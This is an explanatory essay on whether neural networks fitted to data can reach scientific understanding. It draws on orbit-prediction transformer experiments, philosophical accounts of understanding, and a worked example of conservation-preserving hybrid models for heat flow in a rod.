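# Can statistical learning reach scientific understanding? Hybrid models that fix the known physics and learn the rest

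## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Statistical learning means fitting a flexible function to data so that it predicts new data, without building in any physical laws. Neural networks are the best-known example, and scientists now use them to predict the structure of proteins, the weather and the motion of turbulent fluids. Scientific understanding requires more than good predictions. As a working definition, someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can explain it, answer what-if questions about it and apply the explanation to new cases. Researchers disagree about whether statistical learning can reach scientific understanding by itself.

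In *AI Research Associate for Early-Stage Scientific Discovery*, Behandish, Maxwell and de Kleer (2021) of the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) concluded that statistical methods may be accurate in the narrow regimes that people engineer them for, but "are not sufficient to independently acquire deep understandings" of scientific problems. Their reasons were that such methods can rarely judge whether a fit is sound, explain why two things are correlated, or offer guarantees strong enough to replace a differential equation (an equation that describes how a quantity changes in space or time).

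A fit is sound if the function has captured something about the system rather than an accident of the sample, and a low error on the sample doesn't show which. Two measurements can rise together because one drives the other or because something else drives both, and the same curve fits either way. An engineer who uses the equation for heat conduction knows in advance that it conserves energy, but a trained network usually comes with little more than an error rate on some test set. The PARC group's remedy was a hybrid model, in which known science fixes some of the equations and data determine the others.

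Their phrase "not sufficient" still allows statistical methods a part in the work, and "hardly ever" is weaker than "never". The OECD's essay *Artificial intelligence in scientific discovery* makes a much stronger claim, concluding that no amount of data will solve the problem of understanding by statistical computation alone. One of its main arguments is that an ordinary neural network cannot learn to add from examples, because there are infinitely many sums and no training set can contain them all.

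That argument has failed. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a small network trained on a table of sums in clock-style arithmetic, where the count starts again after a maximum. The network first memorised the table. Much later in training it began to get unseen sums right, and researchers who examined its internal workings found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has a group of 28 neurons that handles plain sums as well as questions like which month comes eight months after June. The PARC claim has to be judged on evidence about what fitted models do, because it never relied on an impossibility argument of this kind.

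### Fitting a function and testing it

Suppose someone has measured many pairs of an input x and an output y. A learner starts with a function f that contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the average squared difference between f(x) and y is small. A straight line has two parameters. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a network with 697 parameters on 262,144 sample points to reproduce a landscape with a central peak and a crater. The network's surface, like that of many networks, consists of flat facets joined at the edges. With enough facets, such a surface can match the landscape as closely as one likes within the sampled area. Far enough outside that area, the last facet continues in a straight line, regardless of the landscape's real shape.

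The usual check is to hold back some data during training and measure the error on them afterwards. The test is in-distribution if the held-back cases resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ in kind or range. Freeborn recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it received. The network did well on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, a failure that an in-distribution test would not have revealed.

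"Outside the data" can mean different things. When each input consists of a hundred or more numbers, almost every new case lies outside the region that the training points enclose, so geometrically, nearly all prediction is extrapolation. But real data tend to lie near a much simpler surface within that space, and networks may be interpolating along it. Freeborn thinks both descriptions are probably right. In physics, one can at least name the change, such as a hotter rod, a different shape or another metal. Success under one of these changes is poor evidence of success under the others.

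More than one function always fits the data, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of these functions over others. Experiments in 2017 showed that large networks can memorise randomly assigned labels perfectly, yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. The capacity to memorise therefore doesn't determine what a large network learns, so its inductive bias matters a great deal. Researchers suspect that the training procedure favours simpler functions, but a simpler function may not be physically correct. Building known physics into a model is a way to choose the bias deliberately.

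### Heat in a metal rod

Suppose a metal rod has a burner at one end and ice at the other. If 10 joules of heat enter a thin slice of the rod from the left each second and 7 leave on the right, and nothing else heats or cools the slice, it gains 3 joules a second. This illustrates a conservation law, under which what accumulates in a region equals what flows in, minus what flows out, plus what sources add. The law holds for both copper and steel, but it leaves open most of what one wants to know, because it doesn't determine whether 10 joules enter each second or 2.

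A flux is the amount of heat that crosses from one slice to the next per unit time. A constitutive relation is the rule that gives this flux from the temperature difference between the slices. It depends on the material, and copper carries far more heat than steel for the same difference. Somebody has to measure the relation, and may find that it changes as the metal gets hotter. How much a slice warms when it gains 3 joules also depends on the material and has to be measured.

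Behandish and colleagues call conservation laws a "non-negotiable mathematical truism" and want to use data-driven methods only for the relations that depend on measurement. "Truism" goes a little far, because physicists had to find out by experiment that heat belongs in an energy account. Once it is included, the bookkeeping between neighbouring slices follows from their shared boundary. For the rod, though, it is clear enough which relations to fix and which to learn from data.

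There are two ways to impose the balance on a learned model. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the training error whenever the predicted temperatures break the balance. The trained network may still break it slightly if that fits the readings more closely, and nothing enforces the balance on a rod that the network never trained on. A hard constraint builds the balance into the model's calculations. If the program computes one number for the heat crossing each boundary, subtracts it from the slice on one side and adds it to the slice on the other, no setting of the learned parameters can create or destroy heat. The learned number may still be badly wrong, and could even send heat from the ice towards the burner without breaking the balance. A hard constraint therefore supplies only one of the guarantees that the PARC group found missing.

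### What could count as understanding

Philosophers of science haven't always thought understanding worth defining. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, recount that Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern theory of explanation, regarded it as a psychological by-product of science. They prefer the account of Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, on which people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. This gives a way to test whether someone understands heat conduction or can only run a program that computes it. Someone who understands it can say, before computing anything, that the temperature along the rod will settle into a steady slope from burner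 to ice, and that a copper rod will get there sooner than a steel one of the same size.

According to Woodward (1997), a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if the starting conditions or the surroundings had been different. The natural test is to intervene. Suppose that in every training run the laboratory turned up the burner and a cooling fan together. A function fitted to those runs might predict the rod's temperature well from the fan speed alone, but fail once someone changed the fan speed and left the burner as it was. On Woodward's account, a fitted function that gave the right answers under a wide range of interventions would have explanatory value.

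In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), including De Regt, combine the two ideas. They treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and measure it with three kinds of question. What-questions test access to information, why-questions test the ability to build an explanation, and what-if questions test the ability to use one. For a weight on a spring, a what-if question might be how the period of oscillation changes if the spring is stiffer. A harder one is what happens if the spring breaks, because breaking isn't a variable in the usual formula. The group called on scientific communities to write such tests and pool them into a Scientific Understanding Benchmark. They see no need to look inside the machine, since teachers also assess students by their answers.

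Queloz and Beckmann think this can't be enough. They argue that a model can score highly by using shortcuts, and that a good record on similar cases helps only if one knows which cases are similar. Which cases are similar to a puzzling illness depends on its causes, and those are what the doctor was asking about. They also doubt that abilities go together in language models as they do in people. Barman and colleagues assume that whoever can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions. But many partly independent mechanisms contribute to each of a language model's answers, so competence at one task is weak evidence of competence at another.

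The behavioural approach is more useful for physical systems than the medical example suggests, because one can often run the experiment and check the what-if answer. It fails in conditions that nobody has tried, where some knowledge of how the model reaches its answers is a better guide to whether they are right.

### Prediction, understanding in the model, understanding in people

Much of the argument over the PARC claim mixes three questions: whether a model predicts, whether the model itself understands, and whether people understand the phenomenon through it. For example, the word "independently" in the claim refers to what the method achieves unaided, while the group's demand for interpretable models concerns the scientists who use them.

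Prediction is the easiest to measure. The standard instrument is a benchmark, which [*The Benchmarking Epistemology*]

 divides into four parts: a target to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The example in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Benchmarks have also guided serious science. The protein models that earned John Jumper and Demis Hassabis a Nobel Prize in 2024 had beaten all earlier methods on one. But a score covers cases like those in the evaluation set, and the reasons for the success are a further matter.

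Whether the model understands depends on the standard used. Freeborn sets a deliberately low minimum: the system must contain an internal model that tracks real regularities in its target, and must derive its predictions from that model without relying on memorised cases or luck. Above that minimum, understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could forecast planetary positions over short periods by interpolating between observations. Johannes Kepler derived them from ellipses, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of force. In Freeborn's view, deep learning systems often meet the minimum, but their understanding is "fractured" and falls short of a scientific ideal in which a few explicit principles account for many phenomena. On this reading, the PARC group could be right about "deep" understanding even though networks understand something.

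Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because many parallel mechanisms can make a system more robust. They would rather ask whether sound mechanisms control the output. Researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked what else to check. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the disorder preeclampsia. The researchers traced the computation and found an internal representation of preeclampsia on the path to the answer. When they suppressed it, the model suggested a symptom of a competing diagnosis instead. This is good evidence about one kind of case but much weaker evidence about medicine in general.

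People can gain understanding from a model whether or not the model itself understands anything. Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI. As a microscope, it reveals what experiments can't reach. As a muse, it turns up surprises that scientists then make sense of. For example, a computer search for quantum optics experiments found one with far more entanglement than expected, and the researchers worked out a general principle that they could apply without a computer. As an agent of understanding, AI would make sense of such surprises itself. Krenn and colleagues had found no example of this third role by 2022, and they described the protein predictor AlphaFold as an oracle that didn't directly supply understanding.

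They proposed recognising such an agent by having it teach a theory to a human student. If a referee couldn't distinguish the teacher's explanations from the student's by their quality, the teacher would count as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a poor student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. They would test the student before and after the lessons, and the teacher separately. The separate test matters because an agent can understand something without being able to teach it. Freeborn points out that a physicist who catches a ball has some grasp of its motion that no equation in their head expresses.

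Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that human understanding would remain an aim of science even if AI outperformed people at research. Without that understanding, they say, a community couldn't challenge a result or notice when a reliable system had started to fail. They wouldn't hold back useful findings that people don't yet understand, such as general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a full account of how it works. They would label such results as verified but not yet understood. They concede that explaining what already works takes resources away from finding new things.

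Correct equations do not guarantee understanding either. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) use galaxies as an example in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*. Astronomers know the forces involved and can run simulations that closely match observations, but understanding how galaxies evolve also means grasping which features matter and how behaviour at one scale gives rise to behaviour at another. Some astronomers once dismissed simulations as a substitute for real theory, but the field now accepts them as tools. Opaque learned models may also come to be accepted. Users of a hybrid model with an exact energy balance would already understand that part of it, but they would still have to work out why the whole system behaves as it does.

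## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

Written out step by step, the PARC group's doubt about fitted models comes to something like this:

1. Many different functions fit the same finite set of data.
2. Training rewards a function only for how well it fits those data.
3. Outside the data, the functions that fit give different answers.
4. Understanding a phenomenon requires a function whose answers stay right there.

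The conclusion is that training on data does not by itself produce understanding.

Premises 1 and 3 are close to plain mathematics. If a curve f(x) passes through measured points at x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for any number c, because the extra term is zero at every measured point. At any other point, a large enough c makes the term as large as one likes. In a less artificial example from physics, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravitation, under which the pull falls with the square of the distance, give the same path for one light planet and one star. If a second star comes close, the path is no longer an ellipse, but Newton's law still gives the right answer.

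The conclusion still doesn't follow from the four premises, because a learner's inductive bias might favour the right function even though training never rewarded it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this gap in the argument. It cites the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. A learner that does well in physics must therefore favour the kinds of function that physics uses. Experiments are needed to find out whether a general-purpose network does.

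### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa's group, at Harvard and MIT, tested premise 2 and the gap together by training a network to fit orbits almost perfectly, then checking whether it had also learned Newton's law. The network was a transformer, the type used in today's language models. It takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one.

The group simulated 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system with one star and up to ten planets. The planets moved under Newton's laws, except that the simulation left out their weak pulls on one another. To turn positions into tokens, the group cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and recorded each position as a pair of bin numbers. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

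The trained network reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. One step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about a thousand times smaller. The test systems came from the same simulator as the training systems, so these results measure in-distribution accuracy.

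### The inductive bias probe

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at what it did with a small amount of new information. Their procedure, the inductive bias probe, works like this for orbits:

1. Write down the state, meaning the quantities that fix the future according to the theory. In Newtonian mechanics these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
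2. Make up 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the number to predict is a simple (linear) function of the state, and the function changes from one dataset to the next.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training briefly on the new task.
4. Give all 100 copies the same further orbits and record their predictions.
5. For each pair of orbits, measure how close the two predictions are, averaged over the copies.
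6. Repeat the exercise with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

If m_D(i) is the prediction for orbit i after fine-tuning on dataset D, the closeness of orbits i and j is minus the average over D of (m_D(i) − m_D(j))². The group plotted this closeness against the same quantity for the oracle. A network that extrapolated from the Newtonian state would give points along the 45-degree line.

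The probe tests only whether the network gives similar predictions for orbits in similar states. It doesn't score accuracy, because 100 examples leave room for several extrapolations that Newtonian mechanics would allow. The network often gave different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and it also gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

### Five laws of gravity

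The group then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces. Its predictions were poor.

For a larger test they used about 10,000 simulated systems and had the network predict only the strength of the force. They made the task fairly easy by including two force values from every test system in the training data and scoring the network only at moments when the state closely resembled one from training. Then they used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduced the network's predictions. The search could combine the distance r and the two masses m₁ and m₂ using addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, which is more than enough to write Newton's law. They repeated the search on five random samples of the predictions.

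| Sample | Formula found for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Together, the five show that the network's predictions followed no simple law of mass and distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law in all five samples. The formulas aren't evidence that the network learned five different theories, because symbolic regression always returns the best formula it finds, even when that formula fits badly.

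The oracle simply averaged the forces from the two most similar states in the training data. Its success shows that the force data were good enough for a learner that already had the masses and distances. The transformer had to infer these from positions, and a light planet's own mass was nearly impossible to infer because it hardly affects the planet's orbit. The two force values from each test system were included to make up for this. The group also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both around their common centre reveals each mass. That network's forces gave the formula m₁ / exp(r), in which the force falls with distance at the wrong rate and the other mass is missing.

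### Board games and language models

Orbits might be unrepresentative, so Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two systems with simpler states. One was a line of two to five positions, where the input is a list of moves ("left", "right" or "stay") and the state is the current position. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog moving along a row of lily pads. The other was the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.

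For the five-pad line and Othello, the group assigned each state a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned five kinds of sequence network on a few examples. All five had already learned to continue the sequences legally, every time for the five-pad line and at least 99% of the time for Othello. The group then computed two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. The first is high if sequences that lead to the same state get the same prediction, and the second is high if sequences that lead to different states get different predictions.

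The networks scored well with two pads, but their scores fell as the group added more. With five pads, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same pad alike, while an older design called an LSTM scored 0.78. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer fine-tuned from random settings, without first learning to play Othello, scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures, so learning to play had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

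The reason seems to be that two different boards can allow the same next moves. Training on legal continuations gives no reward for separating such boards, and the trained networks tended to treat them as the same. When the group fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, the drawing often had pieces wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. This is an example of premise 2, because the network kept what its training rewarded and lost some of the rest. It still kept enough to help on a new task, telling which colour had more pieces, where the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

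An appendix describes a small test of three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group gave each model 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force on it, for five solar systems, and asked for the missing values. Most answers were poor. The group told the models that the coordinates belonged to a planet orbiting the sun, but not that the other numbers were forces, so the models had to guess what those numbers measured as well as compute the missing ones. Such a small test of these models is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026.

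### Getting Newton out of a transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues asked why the orbit network had failed and whether small changes would fix it. Their experiments bear on the gap in the argument because they keep the general-purpose network and change only its inductive biases.

Liu's group first attributed the failure to the bins. Each bin is a token, which a transformer stores as a list of numbers that starts out random. Neighbouring bins are about a hundredth of the Earth–sun distance apart, but their lists are at first no more alike than those of any other two bins, so the network has to learn from the data that they are close together. Liu's group examined the network that Vafa's group had released and found that the weighted sum of these numbers that best matched the true coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. When they mapped a circular orbit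 this way, it appeared as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions for two bodies, a network can't compute the distance between them or the gravity that depends on it.

This diagnosis is plausible but perhaps incomplete. The same network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have handled the bins well enough for that purpose. Liu's group also acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a form that a weighted sum would miss.

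In tests with simple sine waves in place of orbits, the map's error followed the rule 1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires a little more than twice the data to keep the map equally accurate. It is simpler to drop the bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa's group had tried plain coordinates instead of bins and found that they worked less well. Liu and colleagues attributed this to accumulating errors. To forecast a long path, the network uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors grow, and the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates worked better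 than bins at every dataset size.

Newton's law still didn't appear. The last change was to the context, the number of past positions that the network receives. Newton's laws give the acceleration of a planet, and over a short time step Δt this means roughly

next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving straight at the same speed, and the last term adds the bend in its path. A network that gets only two positions has no long stretch of orbit to continue, so it has to work out the bend from the planet's position, which amounts to computing the force. With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it.

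Measurements with linear probes agreed with this. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of the numbers inside a trained network that matches a chosen quantity. The network with a context of two positions was Newtonian, since the force matched at an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a context of 100. The network with a context of 100 was Keplerian. It matched the measurements of the ellipse (the lengths of its axes and the direction of its closest point to the sun) at about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for a context of two.

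The Keplerian network predicted better because a fit over many points averages out noise that throws off a calculation from the last two points. This result supports premise 2 more strongly than anything in the original experiment, because anyone who chose between the two networks by prediction error would have kept the one without the force law.

### How much the reply changes

Outside physics, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses the orbit result to warn that a transformer trained on brain recordings might predict the firing of neurons accurately without revealing what the circuit computes. The warning is reasonable, but Liu's experiments contradict the stronger claim that networks fitted to data can't learn the underlying law. The failure came from one way of training a transformer. When the same kind of data was fed in differently, the network learned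 to represent the force without being told about forces.

Liu and colleagues had to build in the assumption that the distant past doesn't matter. They call this assumption minimal, and it is minimal compared with building in Newton's laws of motion, as an earlier group had done to recover gravity from orbits. But they chose a context length of two because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs two positions. A researcher studying an unknown phenomenon could try every context length, but the longest one predicts best, so they couldn't choose by accuracy alone.

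Their task was also easier because all their planets orbited stars of the same mass, so the force depended on position alone. In the original data, the stars differed in mass. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, but finding its star's mass takes at least a third, which shows how sharply the path bends. The exact recipe therefore wouldn't work on the original data, although a slightly longer context might.

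A linear probe finds only what someone thought to look for, as Liu's group say, and they already knew the answer. A probe can also find a quantity that the network doesn't use. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from the network's internal numbers with an R² of 1.00. When they overwrote that reading with the energy of a different swing, the prediction hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in output was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same internal numbers to give the highest point of the swing, which depends on the energy, the correlation rose to 0.97.

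Findings about energy may not carry over to force. A network can step a pendulum forward without computing its energy, but a planet's next position depends directly on the force, so Liu's short-context network probably does use the force it encodes. If overwriting the encoded force bent the planet's predicted path accordingly, that would be much better evidence than a high R².

Neither orbit experiment tests premise 4. Liu's group speculate that only the Newtonian network would predict well in situations very different from its training data. Every orbit in their data was an ellipse, so Kepler's rule held for all of them.

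### Other systems in 2026

Later experiments on other physical systems have had mixed results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the result most favourable to statistical learning in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They further trained six existing video generators, none of which could produce a normal swing, on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. The training only compared the generated video with the true one and included no physics term.

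Five of the six generators tested reproduced a subtle effect in the motion of a pendulum. A pendulum's period is nearly constant for small swings but grows for larger ones, by a factor of about 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians. The period is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, so a generator that ignored it would have lost very little accuracy.

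They did so after seeing two seconds of the motion. Only one generator produced the longer period from a single still picture of a lamp released at 60 degrees, and only in three runs out of four. Another generator, Hunyuan, showed the lamp hanging in the air without moving. Li and colleagues conclude that a model may have learned how a system moves and still fail because it estimates the system's state incorrectly. The poor map that Liu's group found in the orbit network would be a failure of this kind.

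They count a model as having learned a law if the motion it generates obeys that law in new cases, whatever goes on inside the model. A network that only fitted ellipses to planetary orbits would pass the same test. The pendulum result therefore weakens the step from premise 2 to the conclusion, because a faint trace of the law in the data was enough to meet this standard, but it doesn't settle whether the generators learned a law or a very good substitute.

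The evidence from agents that learn to control things is less encouraging. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three systems that contain a world model, an internal predictor of how the surroundings will respond to an action. On simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, systems that earned high rewards could have internal forecasts that went wrong within a few steps. In one system, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts trained to predict reward and choose actions, and planned with the forecasts alone. It did as well as before where the forecasts were accurate, but the pendulum and cart versions that had learned from images did far worse. The removed parts had therefore been making up for a bad model of the physics. Because training rewarded success at the task, these versions could succeed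 without an accurate model. Much of the problem was in estimating velocities from images, so it was again partly a failure to find the state.

Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, tested networks that fill in missing table entries on data generated from 316 physical equations. The networks beat six other methods but showed no sign of using physical units. Units rule out many wrong functions, since no law can add metres to seconds, so a learner that ignores them has to choose among more candidates than necessary. Even a model that fits well can get the quantities physicists care about wrong. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) describes how small local errors in a generated motion, such as that of a double pendulum, carry through into measurements of these quantities.

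### Does it matter that nobody can see inside?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can gain understanding from a network whose workings they can't follow. In her view, the obstacle to understanding is a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty.

She starts with a model whose workings are fully known. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, which showed how mild individual preferences could produce segregation. It didn't show that any real city had become segregated that way. For that, researchers needed evidence about how people choose where to live, and knowing more about the program or the path of a particular coin wouldn't have helped.

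Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque but differ in the evidence linking them to what they predict. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the network can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it explains less about why people fall ill. The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, and its developers took it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. Sullivan holds that it gives no such support, because it partly tracked grooming and the way people pose.

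This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a black box can never help people understand. It is a weaker reply to the four premises, none of which is about opacity. The orbit network also fails Sullivan's standard, because the force experiments are evidence against a link between its workings and gravity. It shows at most that one can forecast orbits without the law.

Liu's two networks are a problem for Sullivan's view. Both predicted orbits, but researchers had to examine their internals to find that one encoded forces and the other ellipses. In that case, the evidence for the link came from making the network less opaque. Sullivan grants that scientists need some general idea of what a model responds to, and she mentions methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classification. Her later paper *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan,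 2022) adds that the more harm a mistake could do, the more outside testing and transparency a model needs.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the term "link uncertainty" misidentifies what we don't know about machine-learning models. In Jensen's view, such a model, unlike Schelling's checkerboard, already has a link to the world because it comes from data, but we don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies it has found. Jensen would class such models as phenomenological, meaning that they describe how quantities vary together without giving the mechanism.

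That description applies to the orbit network that fitted ellipses, to Kepler, and to much of accepted physics. For example, engineers used Joseph Fourier's rule, that the heat flowing through a metal is proportional to the temperature gradient, for most of the nineteenth century before anyone knew that electrons carry most of that heat.

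## How a physical theory divides into balance equations and constitutive relations

Fourier's rule has close relatives. Ohm's law for electric current, Fick's law for a substance spreading through a liquid and Darcy's law for water seeping through soil all have the form

flow = −(material constant) × area × difference / distance,

where the difference is in voltage, concentration or pressure instead of temperature. It isn't obvious why such different processes should share one formula. Enzo Tonti (2013) of the University of Trieste worked on such analogies for about half a century. In *The Mathematical Structure of Classical and Relativistic Physics*, he traces them to geometry: quantities that play the same part in different theories attach to the same kinds of geometric element, and the equations connect those elements in the same way.

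### Where a quantity belongs

Tonti starts from how people measure physical quantities. A thermometer gives the temperature at a point, while a temperature difference is measured along a line joining two points. Heat flows through a surface, and energy is stored in a volume. In time, some quantities refer to an instant, such as the energy content of a body, and others to an interval, such as the heat that crosses a surface.

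The usual notation for a quantity can obscure which element it belongs to. The density of a fluid is mass divided by volume, and mass belongs to a volume, but textbooks write density as a function of position, as if it belonged to points. Tonti's rule is to undo every division by a length, area, volume or time before asking which element the measurement refers to.

Each element also needs an orientation, because most quantities have a sign. For heat, one chooses a direction through the surface, which Tonti calls an outer orientation. For magnetic flux, one chooses a direction around the surface's edge, called an inner orientation, because the flux is measured from the current induced in a coil placed there. The four space elements and two time elements each have two possible orientations, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 possible types of quantity.

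To calculate with these quantities, one divides the region into cells and lays a second, staggered mesh over the first. In the metal rod, the slices are the volumes of one mesh and their centres are the points of the other. Each line joining two neighbouring centres crosses the boundary surface between their slices, and that surface is called the line's dual. The temperature difference is assigned to the line and the heat flux to the surface.

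According to Tonti (2001), in *A Direct Discrete Formulation of Field Laws*, this pattern holds across field theories. Quantities that describe the state of a system, such as temperature, displacement and electric potential, belong to elements with an inner orientation. Quantities that describe its sources, such as heat, force and charge, belong to elements with an outer orientation. He remarked at the time that the reason for this match was unclear. He found the pattern by going through the known theories, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for future ones.

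### Connections and materials

A topological relation links the quantity on an element to the quantity on its boundary. For example, the temperature difference along a line depends only on the temperatures at its two ends. Similarly, the heat that a slice gains from its neighbours depends only on the heat crossing its surface. Tonti calls the amount that sources add to a balance its production, and uses "conservation" only when the production is zero. Topological relations hold for any shape, size and material, including a region that straddles a joint between copper and steel, so the heat leaving the copper at the joint must equal the heat entering the steel.

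A constitutive relation links a quantity to its partner on the dual element, such as the difference along a line to the flux through the surface that the line crosses. It contains lengths, areas and material constants, and it usually holds only over a limited range. Robert Hooke's law for a stretched bar shows how the geometry can be separated from the material. The force is proportional to the stretch, but at first the law used a separate stiffness for each bar. In 1705 Jacob Bernoulli found that the stiffness is proportional to the bar's cross-sectional area and inversely proportional to its length. Dividing out these two factors leaves the elastic modulus, a property of the material that applies to bars of any size.

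Some relations that look fundamental are constitutive. Tonti classifies momentum = mass × velocity this way, and he treats empty space as a medium with its own constants. The history of physics supports his classification of the momentum formula. Relativity kept the balance of momentum but replaced the formula with one in which momentum grows without limit as a body approaches the speed of light.

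### Three nodes in a line

A small network makes the division exact. Take three slices of the rod, shrink each to a node, and number the nodes from the hot end. The incidence matrix d has a row for each connection, with −1 where the connection begins and +1 where it ends:

| Connection | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Let the temperatures be T = (100, 60, 40) degrees. Multiplying d by T subtracts the start of each connection from its end:

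dT = (60 − 100, 40 − 60) = (−40, −20).

This step is topological, because it uses nothing except which nodes touch. The constitutive step needs the conductances, the joules per second that pass along a connection for each degree of difference. If they are 0.5 and 1, the fluxes are

q = (0.5 × 40, 1 × 20) = (20, 20).

The signs flip because heat runs from hot to cold. To find what each node gains, one uses the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, written dᵀ. It subtracts each flux from the node it leaves and adds it to the node it enters:

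dᵀq = (−20, 20 − 20, 20) = (−20, 0, 20).

The middle node gains no net energy and stays at 60 degrees. To hold the ends at 100 and 40, the burner must supply 20 joules a second and the ice must remove 20.

Now replace the flux law with a bad one, perhaps from a network that somebody barely trained, and suppose that it gives fluxes of 31 and 7. The gains become

(−31, 31 − 7, 7) = (−31, 24, 7),

and they still sum to zero. Each row of d contains one −1 and one +1, so every flux enters the total once with each sign. In symbols, with **1** for a column of ones, the total gain is **1**ᵀdᵀq = (d**1**)ᵀq = 0, whatever q may be. Trask, Huang and Hu (2020), in *Enforcing exact physics in scientific machine learning*, rely on this property when they let neural networks supply the fluxes: conservation holds to the precision of the computer however badly the training went.

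For the same reason, conservation of energy is not evidence that the flux law is right. Under the bad law, the middle node gains 24 joules a second when it should gain none. Checking the total energy can't reveal this error, but a thermometer on that node would show it at once.

### Closing the loop

Suppose a third connection runs from node 3 back to node 1. Its difference is 100 − 40 = 60, and the differences around the loop are −40, −20 and 60, which sum to zero. They would do so for any temperatures, since

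(T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₂) + (T₁ − T₃) = 0.

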